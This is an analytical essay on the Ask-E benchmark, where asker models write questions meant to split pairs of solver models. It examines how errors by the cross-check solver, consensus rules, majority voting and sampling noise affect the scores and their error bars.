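In Ask-E, the same question can succeed with one pair and fail with another, whereas in an ordinary benchmark, whether an answer is right doesn't depend on which other models take the test. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a study of how models represent their own chances of success, likewise describes difficulty as depending on who faces the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 44.9% is therefore a result against these 190 pairs under these settings. If stronger boundary solvers join the set, every asker's score may change even though the askers haven't, and someone would have to rerun the old askers to compare them with new ones.

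The highest possible score is unknown, but we can work out how well an asker could do by using one question in every session. Suppose that *k* of the 20 boundary solvers match the cross-check answer and the rest don't. The question then splits every pair made up of one solver from each group:

pairs split = k(20 − k)

| Solvers that match | Pairs split | Share of the 190 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 10.0% |
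| 18 | 36 | 18.9% |
| 15 | 75 | 39.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 52.6% |

A question that exactly half of the solvers answer correctly would score 52.6%, which is more than any asker has scored by adapting to each pair. Such a question would be hard to find, because an asker interacts with only two solvers in a session and keeps no information from other sessions. But because the same question could score that high with every pair, a score in the forties is not by itself evidence that an asker adapted to the pair.

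### Do askers fit their questions to the pair?

To find out how much the probing rounds contribute, Pratt and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 50 questions with the usual task description but no probing. They graded each question against all 190 pairs of solvers, for 9,500 outcomes. Only 16.3% were calibrated, mostly with pairs that included one of the weakest solvers, and 81.7% were too easy. Going by the table above, we would see about these rates if only one or two of the 20 solvers got a typical question wrong.

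Since the score with probing is 44.9%, Pratt and colleagues conclude that most of it comes from fitting questions to particular pairs rather than from writing questions that are difficult in general. The experiment can't really establish this, because the 50 questions were too easy. The asker wrote them without probing, so it had no idea how strong the solvers were. Probing may help by revealing something about the pair, or merely by showing the asker that it should write harder questions. A better control would be to take the final questions written for one pair and grade them on other pairs. If they split the other pairs nearly as often, then fitting them to the original pair added little.

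The difficulty test with Qwen3.5-2B is more direct evidence. The strongest askers wrote harder questions for the two Gemini models than for the two small ones. They must have been responding to what they saw, since they had no other information about which pair they had.

But the test can't show whether they changed it by the right amount. Qwen3.5-2B is so much weaker than the two Gemini models that a question it fails may fall between their ability levels or far beyond both. The test also covers only two of the 190 pairs, from opposite ends of the range, where adapting is easiest to detect. Pratt and colleagues call Qwen3.5-2B an independent solver. It is in neither pair, but it is one of the benchmark's 20 boundary solvers.

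Henniger and Poesia made a fuller check of this kind. They gave the valid puzzles from their contest to three solvers, one of which had also been a contestant, and the solvers solved between 57% and 81% of them. Ranking the puzzle authors by the average failure rate on their puzzles gave almost the same order as the contest, with a correlation of 0.99. They conclude that the contest measures the difficulty of the puzzles rather than the quirks of particular opponents. For Ask-E, several solvers of graded strength would show how difficult a question is much better than one weak solver would. But a correlation that high would be a mixed result, because an asker is supposed to look for quirks, such as Ministral 3B's trouble with counting strings, and general difficulty would not capture them.

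### Comparing the askers

Five askers are very few to support the claim that the score rises with general ability. The cleanest comparisons are within model families, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 19.7 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3.5-27B scores 10.2 points higher than Qwen3.5-4B. These gaps are too large to be sampling noise, but if calibration were unrelated to ability, the larger model would still score higher in both families one time in four.

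Psychologists say a test has construct validity when its scores are good evidence about what it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues explain that the results should correlate with those of tests of similar abilities, and only those. Henniger and Poesia checked the first part with 18 models and found rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.84 with five established benchmarks. Five askers are too few to do this properly. Even a strong correlation would not show what Ask-E adds to an ordinary mathematics benchmark, so its makers would need cases where the two benchmarks give different results for a good reason.

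The askers also ran at different levels of thinking, which can matter as much as the choice of model. In Xu and colleagues' contest, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest author rating (1624) at a high thinking setting but ranked tenth (1208) at a low one. In Henniger and Poesia's work, GPT-5.5 won 38.2% of its rounds as an author with full thinking and 9.5% with little thinking.

The effect on Ask-E scores may be smaller. With little thinking, GPT-5.5 gave a wrong solution to 66.4% of its own puzzles, up from 9.7% at full thinking, but Ask-E doesn't penalize such errors directly. On the puzzles GPT-5.5 solved correctly, its opponents failed 28.3% of the time, down from 42.3%. That difference is still large enough to reorder the askers in Ask-E. Gemini 3.1 Pro led there despite a low setting, so extra thinking can't explain its lead. The near tie between DeepSeek V4 Pro, which ran on high, and Qwen3.5-27B,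 which ran with thinking off, is very weak evidence of which would write better questions under equal conditions.

The choice of boundary solvers could also favour some askers. Eight of the 20 solvers are Qwen models. Two more, which Pratt and colleagues list under DeepSeek, are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its larger R1 model. Half of the solvers are therefore based on Qwen, and 145 of the 190 pairs contain at least one of them. If Qwen askers are better at predicting where these solvers will make mistakes, they have an advantage in most sessions. Henniger and Poesia looked for a related effect and found that models were no more likely to solve a puzzle when it came from their own laboratory. This is reassuring, but their study used different puzzles and mostly different models.

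The two Qwen askers are also boundary solvers, which affects a tenth of their sessions. Even if an asker did 20 points better in those sessions, its overall score would rise by only 2 points. That would be enough to decide the close comparisons, between Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro and between Qwen3.5-4B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but not the others. Pratt and colleagues have released the session records, so anyone can recalculate the scores without the affected sessions.

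Gemini 3.1 Pro is both the top asker and the cross-check solver, so its grading could be biased in its own favour. However, Claude Opus 5, whose maker has no model among the askers or boundary solvers, gave nearly the same scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also 7.5 points ahead of the next asker, so any such bias can explain only a small part of its lead.

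## What happens to the score when the cross-check solver is wrong?

Sometimes the cross-check solver gives the same wrong answer three times. The session then passes the consensus test, and Ask-E grades both boundary solvers against that wrong answer. This doesn't always change the asker's score, because the score counts only calibrated sessions.

### Lost splits and false splits

The right answer to the earlier question about squares on a 5-by-5 grid is 50, but the cross-check solver answers 30 all three times. In this table, 40 and 45 stand for any wrong answers other than 30.

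| Boundary solvers | Label if the cross-check answer were 50 | Label with 30 | Calibrated sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | Too easy | Too hard | No change |
| 50 and 40 | Calibrated | Too hard | One lost |
| 50 and 30 | Calibrated | Calibrated | No change |
| 40 and 30 | Too hard | Calibrated | One gained |
| 40 and 45 | Too hard | Too hard | No change |
| 30 and 30 | Too hard | Too easy | No change |

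If both boundary solvers are right, the question was too easy and the asker would have failed anyway, so the cross-check solver's mistake only changes the recorded reason. If one boundary solver is right and the other makes a different mistake from the cross-check solver, a true split goes unrecorded and the asker gets no credit for a good question. If one is right and the other makes the same mistake as the cross-check solver, the session still counts because one answer matches, but the credit goes to the solver that got the question wrong.

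If neither boundary solver is right, the correct label is "too hard", which earns the asker nothing. The question is falsely labeled a split if exactly one of them gives the same wrong answer as the cross-check solver. If neither does, the label is still "too hard". If both do, the label is wrongly "too easy", but the asker still earns nothing.

A false split therefore needs a shared error. Without shared errors, the three rows containing a boundary answer of 30 disappear, and the cross-check solver's mistakes can only lower the score:

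reported rate = (true splits on which the cross-check solver is right) / (number of sessions)

With shared errors, the number of calibrated sessions changes by the number of false splits minus the number of lost ones.

Researchers in medicine and satellite mapping see a similar pattern, because they often have to grade classifiers against imperfect labels. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, explains that measured accuracy is usually too low when the labels' errors are unrelated to the classifier's, but can be too high when the two largely coincide. In one of Foody's simulations, 30% of the labels are wrong and the classifier makes the same mistake in all of those cases. The classifier is right half the time, no better than a coin toss, but it agrees with the labels 80% of the time.

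Foody's classifiers choose between two labels, so any two mistakes on the same case are identical. If an Ask-E question also had only two possible answers, a wrong cross-check answer could never change the score, because whenever the boundary solvers disagreed, exactly one of them would match the cross-check answer, right or wrong. A wrong cross-check answer can lose a split only when the question allows more than one wrong answer, as most questions with numerical answers do.

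When the solver is wrong, a model's wrong answer is still graded correctly if it differs from the solver's. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this a "lucky hit" in *TTRL*. They trained models on questions without an answer key, using the majority vote among a model's own answers as the label. On a set of American competition problems, the vote was initially right only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were correct because the model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the wrong label too. *TR-ICRL* (2026) reports the same effect, with 16.56% of labels and 71.71% of rewards correct.

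These figures are less impressive than they look. Zuo and colleagues' model solved only 12.9% of the problems before training, so a grader that marked every answer wrong would have been right about 87% of the time. Lucky hits also help only when the answer being graded is wrong. In Ask-E, they stop most questions that neither boundary solver can answer from counting as successes, but they don't help with a true split, because the solver with the right answer no longer matches the cross-check solver.

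### An example with 1,000 sessions

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose an asker has 1,000 sessions, and the cross-check solver gives a unanimous wrong answer in 50 of them.

| Boundary solvers | Sessions | True splits | Scored splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| One right, the other wrong in its own way | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| One right, the other shares the error | 2 | 2 | 2 |
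| Neither right, exactly one shares the error | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Neither right, none or both share the error | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 20 | 5 |

The asker actually split the pair in 20 of these sessions but gets credit for 5. Losing 15 sessions out of 1,000 lowers its calibration rate by 1.5 percentage points, so a true rate of 40% would be reported as 38.5%.

A different mix could raise the score. The cross-check solver is most likely to fail on hard questions, where the boundary solvers will usually fail too, so there are few true splits to lose. Suppose exactly one boundary solver is right in 5 of the 50 sessions, and the other doesn't repeat the cross-check solver's wrong answer. Those 5 true splits are lost. Neither boundary solver is right in the other 45 sessions, but if exactly one gives the same wrong answer as the cross-check solver in 12 of them, those count as false splits and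 the score rises by 0.7 points overall. In any mix, 50 wrong cross-check answers in 1,000 sessions can't move the score by more than 5 points.

Nobody has checked how often the cross-check solver is wrong, but the published results put an upper limit on how many splits were lost to its errors. A split lost to a unanimous wrong answer always gets the label "too hard". In the May version, no more than 12% of any asker's sessions had that label, so lost splits can't exceed that share. The actual share is probably much smaller, since many of those questions must have been too hard for both solvers or badly worded.

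Another result suggests that the cross-check solver doesn't often make the same mistakes as small models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro's calibrated sessions, Pratt and colleagues counted how often the weaker boundary solver was the one that matched, taking the weaker to be the one with fewer matches across the pair's ten questions. This happened in 75 of 853 sessions (8.8%), but in only 9 of 288 (3.1%) when one solver had fewer than 4 billion parameters and the other more than 8 billion. If shared mistakes were common, the small models would have matched more often.

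Errors that the cross-check solver shares with the stronger solver in a pair would be harder to notice, because the credit would go to the solver we expect to win. They may also be more common, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more wrong answers when they are accurate or come from the same company. Three boundary solvers are Gemini models, like the cross-check solver, and 51 of the 190 pairs contain exactly one of these three.

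The cross-check solver's errors may also affect some askers more than others, because it will be wrong more often on hard questions than on easy ones. If it were wrong in 5% of a strong asker's sessions and 1% of a weak asker's, with the mix in the table, the strong asker would lose 1.5 points and the weak asker 0.3. That would narrow the gap between them by 1.2 points, which is small compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 7.5 points but larger than the gap between second and third place.

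### Are wrong answer keys worse?

Pratt and colleagues' argument implies that a wrong cross-check answer does less harm than a wrong key, but the arithmetic gives this only limited support. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have wrong keys, and a model's true accuracy is the same on those items as on the rest. If the model never gives the wrong answer in the key, its score falls by 2 points if its true accuracy is 40% and by 4.5 points if it is 90%.

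The asker in the example had a true rate of 40% and lost 1.5 points. It would also have lost 2 without the shared errors, which preserved two true splits and added three false ones. So cross-check errors and wrong keys lower results by about the same amount at the same score. Cross-check errors lower the scores of Ask-E's askers less than wrong keys lower a leading model's score on an ordinary benchmark, mainly because no asker splits even half of its pairs.

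The cross-check errors in the example produce wrong labels in at least 31 of the 50 sessions, whereas the model with 40% accuracy would get 20 wrong grades. Ten of the 31 are "too hard" labels that should be "too easy", which doesn't change the score but distorts the account of why askers fail.

The cross-check solver's errors also matter in training. Pratt and colleagues gave the asker a reward of 1 for a calibrated question, 0.2 for one that was too easy and −0.2 for one that was too hard. The current version of the asker did the cross-checking and answered each question only once. One of the 12 boundary solvers, which belonged to 11 of the 66 pairs, was the original Qwen3.5-4B, the model the asker was being trained from. Two versions of one model are likely to share mistakes, and a false split caused by a shared mistake earned the full reward. The asker still improved at competition problems,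 so these rewards evidently didn't ruin the training, but they may have made it less effective.

Real answer keys can be wrong on far more than 5% of problems. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check the 50 problems of CMT-Benchmark, a test of advanced condensed matter theory. They repaired the question or the reference answer in 29 problems and removed one. After these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grading program.

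Wrong keys also give undeserved credit. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) tested 16 systems that turn ordinary questions into database queries, before and after correcting the reference queries. On average, the corrections changed the grades of 16.4 of a system's answers from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong, and they changed the ranking considerably. The original references had therefore given undeserved credit about half as often as they had marked right answers wrong. If false splits were half as common as lost splits in the 1,000-session example, there would be 9 of them instead of 3. More labels would be wrong, but the score would be closer to the truth, falling by only 0.9 points.

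When an answer key contains an error, its makers can correct it once for every model tested later. In Ask-E, each asker writes new questions, so the cross-check solver makes new mistakes, but an asker can't have memorized these mistakes.

### Regrading with Claude Opus 5

Pratt and colleagues regraded the sessions with Claude Opus 5, keeping the questions and the boundary solvers' answers. Claude Opus 5 answered each question once instead of three times. No asker's calibration rate changed by more than 0.6 points, or about 11 sessions, and the ranking stayed the same.

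Part of this small change may come from the different number of answers. With a single answer, there is no second answer to compare it with, so sessions that had a bad cross-check under the standard grading could now count as calibrated. These were at most 1% of any asker's sessions, so if 40% of them became calibrated, the rate would rise by at most 0.4 points.

Changing the grader can change how models rank. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) had two models, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, mark five models' answers to 4,181 olympiad-level problems against a key, and the two judges ranked the five models differently. Mathematicians then examined 100 answers on which the judges disagreed. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the cases where the problem and key were sound, usually because it misjudged whether two expressions were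 equal.

Those judges only compared answers, whereas a cross-check solver has to work them out. The regrading of Ask-E replaced the solver but kept the procedure for comparing answers, so it can't reveal mistakes in that procedure, which can be serious. Ansari and colleagues describe a case in which a physics benchmark's grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. Ask-E's additional check by a language model should catch most cases like this, but any it missed would be in both gradings.

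### Changes that cancel out

The small changes in the totals don't prove that the two cross-check solvers were usually right. Suppose each is wrong in 50 of the 1,000 sessions in the example, but never in the same session, and both have the mix of errors in the table. Grading by either one would give a rate of 38.5% instead of 40%. Switching from one to the other would add 21 calibrated sessions and remove 21 others, leaving the total the same.

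This kind of cancelling happens in practice. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that compressing a model so that it takes fewer resources to run can turn right answers wrong and wrong answers right in similar numbers, leaving its accuracy nearly unchanged. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and the originals. Accuracy was exactly the same in 145 of them, but some individual results had changed in 128 of those. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right. Exact ties are more likely to occur by chance with so few questions.

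The regrading covered five askers, which limits how far gains and losses could have cancelled out. Suppose 200 of each asker's 1,900 sessions had changed, and each change was equally likely to add or remove a calibrated session. The net change would then typically be √200, or about 14 sessions, which is 0.7 points. It would take some luck for all five askers to stay within 0.6 points. It is therefore unlikely that many more than a tenth of the sessions changed, unless something kept the gains and losses balanced. Pratt and colleagues could settle this by publishing how many sessions changed in each direction.

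Regrading also misses errors that both cross-check solvers make. If Claude Opus 5 also counts only the 30 upright squares on the grid, a false split remains in the score. Using a model from another company makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that confident errors recur across models from different companies.

The cross-check solver's errors matter most when the questions are hard for it too, so a cross-check solver as capable as the boundary solvers may not be enough. Suppose the stronger boundary solver answers half of the hardest questions correctly and the weaker one answers none. If the cross-check solver is also right on half of them, independently and with no shared errors, it will miss half of the true splits, the questions that only the stronger solver answers correctly. The reported split rate would then be 25% instead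 of 50%.

This is probably not the main reason askers do worst with two strong boundary solvers. Lost splits are labeled "too hard", whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions for those pairs tend to be too easy. But the problem could grow as stronger boundary solvers join the benchmark. On the corrected physics questions in Ansari and colleagues' audit, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 88% and 91% on three benchmarks drawn from existing exercises and exams, but 54.6% on CritPt, a set of research-level problems. It used a high level of thinking there, compared with a low level in Ask-E.

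An overall rate can hide this kind of trouble, because most of the 190 pairs include at least one small model and don't need such hard questions. Ballon and colleagues found that the choice of judge mattered most on the hardest problems. For one model, the gap between the two judges' scores grew from 3.3 points on the easiest group to 12.0 on the hardest. Comparing the two cross-check solvers only on pairs of strong boundary solvers would be a harder test of Ask-E's grading than comparing them on all the sessions.

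## How much noise does agreement across repeated samples remove?

Ask-E's consensus rule requires three identical answers from the cross-check solver. This filters out answers the solver gives only occasionally, but not mistakes it makes every time.

### When three answers agree

Suppose that on a given question the solver gives the right answer with probability *p* and wrong answer *j* with probability *q<sub>j</sub>*. If its three answers are independent, they are all right with probability *p*³, and they all equal wrong answer *j* with probability *q<sub>j</sub>*³. Therefore

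chance of consensus = p³ + Σ<sub>j</sub> q<sub>j</sub>³

share of consensus answers that are right = p³ / (p³ + Σ<sub>j</sub> q<sub>j</sub>³)

The result depends heavily on how the wrong answers are distributed.

| Right answer | Wrong answers | Chance of consensus | Consensus answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | six, at 5% each | 34.4% | 99.8% |
| 70% | one, at 30% | 37.0% | 92.7% |
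| 20% | one, at 80% | 52.0% | 1.5% |

If a solver is wrong 30% of the time and its errors are split evenly among six wrong answers, each has a 5% chance. Three samples will all give a particular one of them only once in 8,000 attempts, so nearly every consensus is right. If the solver instead gives the same wrong answer every time it errs, about one consensus answer in 14 is wrong.

In the bottom row, the solver's most common answer is wrong. A single sample is right one time in five, but a consensus answer is right only about one time in 65. This solver also reaches consensus more often than the other two, so frequent agreement doesn't indicate accuracy here.

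With only two possible answers, the rule cubes the odds. Odds of 7 to 3 in favour of the right answer become 343 to 27, or about 13 to 1, while odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 64. Consensus therefore reduces random variation but strengthens whichever answer was already more likely, even if it is wrong. On three sets of medical questions in *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), 13% to 22% of the answers a model gave eight times out of eight were wrong.

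The formula assumes that the samples are independent given the solver's probability of choosing each answer to the question. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. For each question, they estimated how often a model chose each wrong answer, simulated independent draws with those probabilities, and compared the results with real cases in which the most common answer was wrong. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement among the samples.

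In Ding's study, 53 participants from a graduate computer science course wrote their own prompts for GPT-4.1. A calculation that treated the resulting answers as independent reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on multiple-choice science questions but only 59% to 78% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Letting the model's answer probabilities vary between participants more than accounts for the missing agreement. Ask-E uses the same prompt for all three cross-check answers, so treating them as independent is probably a reasonable approximation.

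### Majority votes

A majority vote takes the most common answer, even if fewer than half of the samples give it. With three samples and two possible answers, the vote is right if at least two samples are. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, analyses this case, where the chance of a right vote is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

If *p* is 70%, the vote is right 78.4% of the time, and if *p* is 20%, it is right 10.4% of the time. At exactly 50%, voting changes nothing. Taking three votes raises or lowers the chance of a right answer by at most 9.6 percentage points on any question.

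Requiring all samples to agree has a stronger effect than taking a majority vote, whether the solver is usually right or usually wrong. With three samples and two possible answers, a solver that is right 70% of the time produces a consensus answer that is right 92.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a majority vote. If the solver is right only 20% of the time, the figures are 1.5% and 10.4%. But consensus often produces no answer. With a 70/30 split, three samples disagree 63% of the time and ten samples disagree 97% of the time. Adding samples therefore makes a consensus rule reject more questions, whereas it makes a majority vote more stable.

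As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the vote settles on the solver's most common answer. How quickly it settles depends on the lead over the runner-up. If *K* is the number of samples, *A* the number of possible answers and *γ* the difference in probability between the top two, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that

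chance that the vote gives the most common answer ≥ 1 − (A − 1) exp(−Kγ² / 2)

If a solver gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, the bound guarantees at least a 95% chance that the more probable answer wins the vote after 38 samples. At 55% and 45%, the same guarantee takes 600 samples. The bound is cautious, so fewer samples will usually be enough, but many more are needed when the two probabilities are close.

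The most common answer may be wrong. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 attempts by a very small Llama model at each of 500 competition problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting over about 64 samples raised this to 45%, and further samples added little, although at least one of the 256 attempts was right on 88% of the problems. When the most common answer to a problem is wrong but the model sometimes finds the right one, more votes make the right answer less likely to win.

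In that data, the model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. Most of the vote's successes therefore came from problems that the model usually got wrong, where the right answer won because the wrong answers were scattered. A consensus rule would reject most of these problems. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) gives an example of such a distribution, in which the possible answers are 111 (40%), 1 (25%), 2 (20%) and 702 (15%). A vote over enough samples will almost certainly pick 111. Three samples all agree only 9% of the time, and in three out of ten of those cases they agree on a different answer.

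Majority voting can also raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) took 64 samples from two small models on each of 198 questions from GPQA. Compared with a single answer, a majority vote lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for a Qwen model and 65.7% for a Llama model. Average accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting raised accuracy by as much as 66 or 70 points on a few questions. Each question had four options, so wrong answers could be split among only three. Voting may do less harm on questions with numerical answers, like those in Ask-E, where wrong answers can vary more.

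### The consensus rule in Ask-E

The three cross-check answers disagree in at most 1% of any asker's sessions. In the other 99%, a grader that used only the first answer would have used the same one, so requiring agreement removes very little noise. If a solver strays from its usual answer with a small probability *ε*, three answers disagree about 3*ε* of the time. A disagreement rate of 1% therefore means that the solver strays about once in 300 answers, and it will almost never give the same stray answer three times in a row. Nearly all the wrong answers that pass the check must be ones that the solver gives repeatedly. We would expect a disagreement rate this low from a solver that is almost always right, but also from one that always makes the same mistakes.

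The rule is more useful as a guard against questions with no stable answer, which is how Pratt and colleagues describe it. Suppose a question is ambiguous and the cross-check solver picks one of two readings at random. Its three answers agree a quarter of the time, so the rule rejects 75% of such questions. If there are ten equally likely answers, it rejects 99%. But if the solver picks one reading 80% of the time, the question passes in about half the sessions. If the solver always picks the same reading, the rule can't detect the ambiguity.

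The rule would reject three quarters of evenly ambiguous questions, and it rejects at most 1% of sessions, so probably no more than about 1.3% of the askers' questions were evenly ambiguous. The rule may still matter for a future asker that writes vaguer questions.

### Boundary solvers answer only once

Most of the noise in a session probably comes from the boundary solvers, which answer the final question once each at a temperature of 0.7. Small models are much less stable than large ones at that setting. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (*Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, 2026) asked six models each question from a general knowledge test ten times. The three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave the same answer at least nine times on 25% to 62% of the questions. The three models with 50 to 80 billion did so on 91% to 98%.

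Twelve of Ask-E's 20 boundary solvers have 8 billion parameters or fewer. They are newer than the models in that study and face a different kind of question, so its percentages won't apply to them. But Ask-E takes three answers from the solver that hardly varies and only one each from solvers that probably vary a good deal.

A single answer can also understate a solver's ability. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, is one of the boundary solvers. When Komiyama and colleagues tested it on the 2025 AIME problems, a single answer was right 76.3% of the time and a majority vote of five was right 85.4% of the time. They estimate that accuracy would reach 90% with unlimited votes. So on many of these problems, the model usually finds the right answer but sometimes misses it.

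This affects how we should read a split. Let *p<sub>1</sub>* be the chance that the stronger solver matches the cross-check answer and *p<sub>2</sub>* the chance that the weaker one does. We can rearrange the chance of a split to separate the gap between them from luck:

p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) = (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>) + 2p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)

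The first term on the right is the gap. The second is twice the chance that the weaker solver matches while the stronger one misses. That chance is doubled because luck produces as many splits favoring the stronger solver as favoring the weaker one.

| Stronger solver matches | Weaker solver matches | Chance of a split | From the gap | From luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 48% | 52% | 52 points | 0 points |
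| 90% | 20% | 74% | 70 points | 4 points |
| 60% | 40% | 52% | 20 points | 32 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 50 points |

The solvers in the bottom row could be two copies of the same model. Running more sessions doesn't remove the luck, because each lucky split adds to the asker's score. A larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the gap and the luck combined.

### Which solver wins the split?

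The weaker solver matched in only 8.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's splits, and in 3.1% when the two solvers differed widely in size. It would match more often if many splits were due to luck. Pratt and colleagues also report that one solver won most of the splits in most pairs, and that the pairs with an even division were mostly similar in ability. They conclude that the asker finds consistent gaps in ability rather than random variation.

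The 8.8% gives a rough estimate of how much of the score is luck. The stronger solver won 778 splits and the weaker one 75, and the difference of 703 estimates how much the gap between the solvers contributes. That is 37.0 points of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 44.9%, which leaves 7.9 points for luck. Some of those 7.9 points may reflect real ability, because a solver that is weaker overall can be better at a particular kind of problem.

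However, the 8.8% is biased downward because Pratt and colleagues decided which solver was weaker by counting matches in the same sessions. Questions that both solvers matched add equally to both counts, so the "weaker" solver is the one that won fewer of the pair's splits, and it can never win more than half of them. If a pair split only once, the winner counts as the stronger solver.

The 8.8% should therefore be compared with a figure lower than 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro split each pair 4.5 times on average. If a fair coin decided every split, the solver with fewer wins would take about 31% of them in a pair with four or five splits. The observed 8.8% is far below that, so luck alone can't explain the results.

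The bias is largest for evenly matched pairs. If all 75 of the weaker solvers' wins came from such pairs, with four or five splits each, the true share would be about 14% instead of 8.8%. When one solver is clearly stronger, ten questions are nearly always enough to rank the two correctly, so the 3.1% for widely separated pairs should need little correction.

Pratt and colleagues could easily avoid the bias by using the other four askers' sessions to decide which solver in each pair is weaker, then counting that solver's wins in Gemini 3.1 Pro's ten sessions. Each of the other askers also had ten sessions with every pair, so 40 sessions would be available for deciding which solver is weaker.

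### More answers from each boundary solver

Letting noisy boundary solvers answer more than once can reduce the noise, but how much it helps depends on the rule applied to their answers. The table compares three rules for a pair with no gap and a pair with a wide gap.

| Rule for a split | Both solvers match 50% of the time | One matches 90%, the other 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One answer each, exactly one matches | 50.0% | 74.0% |
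| Three answers each, exactly one solver matches at least twice | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Three answers each, one solver always matches and the other never does | 3.1% | 37.3% |

Requiring at least two matches in three answers makes a good question more likely to succeed. But two solvers that each match 50% of the time still split half the time, because a majority vote has no effect at that rate. At other rates, it does reduce luck. If both solvers match 30% of the time, taking three answers from each lowers the chance of a split from 42% to 34%, and taking fifteen lowers it to under 10%.

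The strictest rule nearly eliminates lucky splits, but it also rejects half of the successes on the good question, since even a solver that matches 90% of the time matches three times in a row only 73% of the time. Scores under this rule would be much lower than today's, though a success would be better evidence of a gap.

Ask-E could also keep its present rule and measure the noise separately. Liu shows that two answers per question are enough to estimate how much a model's results vary between attempts, because if the model is right with probability *q*, exactly one of two attempts is right with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Ask-E would put the final questions to the boundary solvers again and count how many splits recur with the same winner. If both solvers are right 50% of the time, a split would recur a quarter of the time. If a solver that is right 90% of the time beat one that is right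 20% of the time, the split would recur about 70% of the time.

A second round would take 3,800 more answers from the boundary solvers for each asker, on top of the present 19,000. Dropping two of the three cross-check answers would save the same number of calls. The benchmark would lose its check for unstable questions, but many of them would still show up when a boundary solver changed its answer.

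Taking three answers to each question would add 7,600 answers. Komiyama and colleagues reduce the number needed by stopping once the answers agree strongly enough. On 500 competition problems, this matched the accuracy of ten votes per problem with an average of about three.

### Error bars

Apart from lucky splits, each score has a margin of sampling error of about 2.2 points, based on 1,900 sessions. It would be about 7 points with one run through the 190 pairs instead of ten.

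The margin of error is wider when comparing two askers, because both scores are uncertain. For the scores in Ask-E, that margin is about 3 points if all sessions are treated as independent. Confirming a gap of 0.2 points, like the one between Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, would require roughly 450,000 sessions per asker.

Pratt and colleagues calculate their error bars from the variation between the ten runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticizes using this method on ordinary benchmarks on two grounds. One is that repeated runs use the same questions, so the variation between them leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. This criticism hardly applies to Ask-E, where the asker writes new questions in every run.

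Wang also objects that a handful of overall scores gives a poor estimate of how much scores vary, and that objection does apply. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, this estimate had about 500 times the variance of one calculated question by question. With ten runs, the estimated spread is typically off by about a quarter. Ask-E's makers could get a steadier estimate by measuring the variation within each pair's ten sessions and averaging over the 190 pairs.

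Neither method covers uncertainty about the choice of boundary solvers. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, give a formula for a benchmark with *n* questions and *k* answers to each, which we can adapt by treating pairs as the questions and sessions as the answers. If *μ* is the average success rate and *σ* is the standard deviation of the true rates across pairs, then

variance of the score = (μ − μ² − σ²) / (nk) + σ² / n

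More sessions per pair shrink the first term but not the second. Suppose *σ* is 20 points, which is only a guess. With *n* = 190 and *k* = 10, the first term alone gives Gemini 3.1 Pro's score a margin of about 2.0 points, which is the right margin if we care only about these 190 pairs. To estimate how the asker would do on other pairs of the same kind, we need both terms, and the margin rises to 3.5 points. Unlimited sessions would reduce that margin only to 2.8 points.

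The real uncertainty about other solvers is larger, because the 190 pairs are combinations of only 20 models, and one unusual model affects 19 of the pairs. Comparisons between askers are less affected because every asker faces the same pairs. A pair that is hard to split tends to lower all their scores, so much of the effect cancels when we subtract one score from another. Wang recommends paired comparisons for this reason. For Ask-E, this would mean calculating the difference between two askers' scores on each pair and then averaging the differences.

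## When is agreement between models good evidence that an answer is right?

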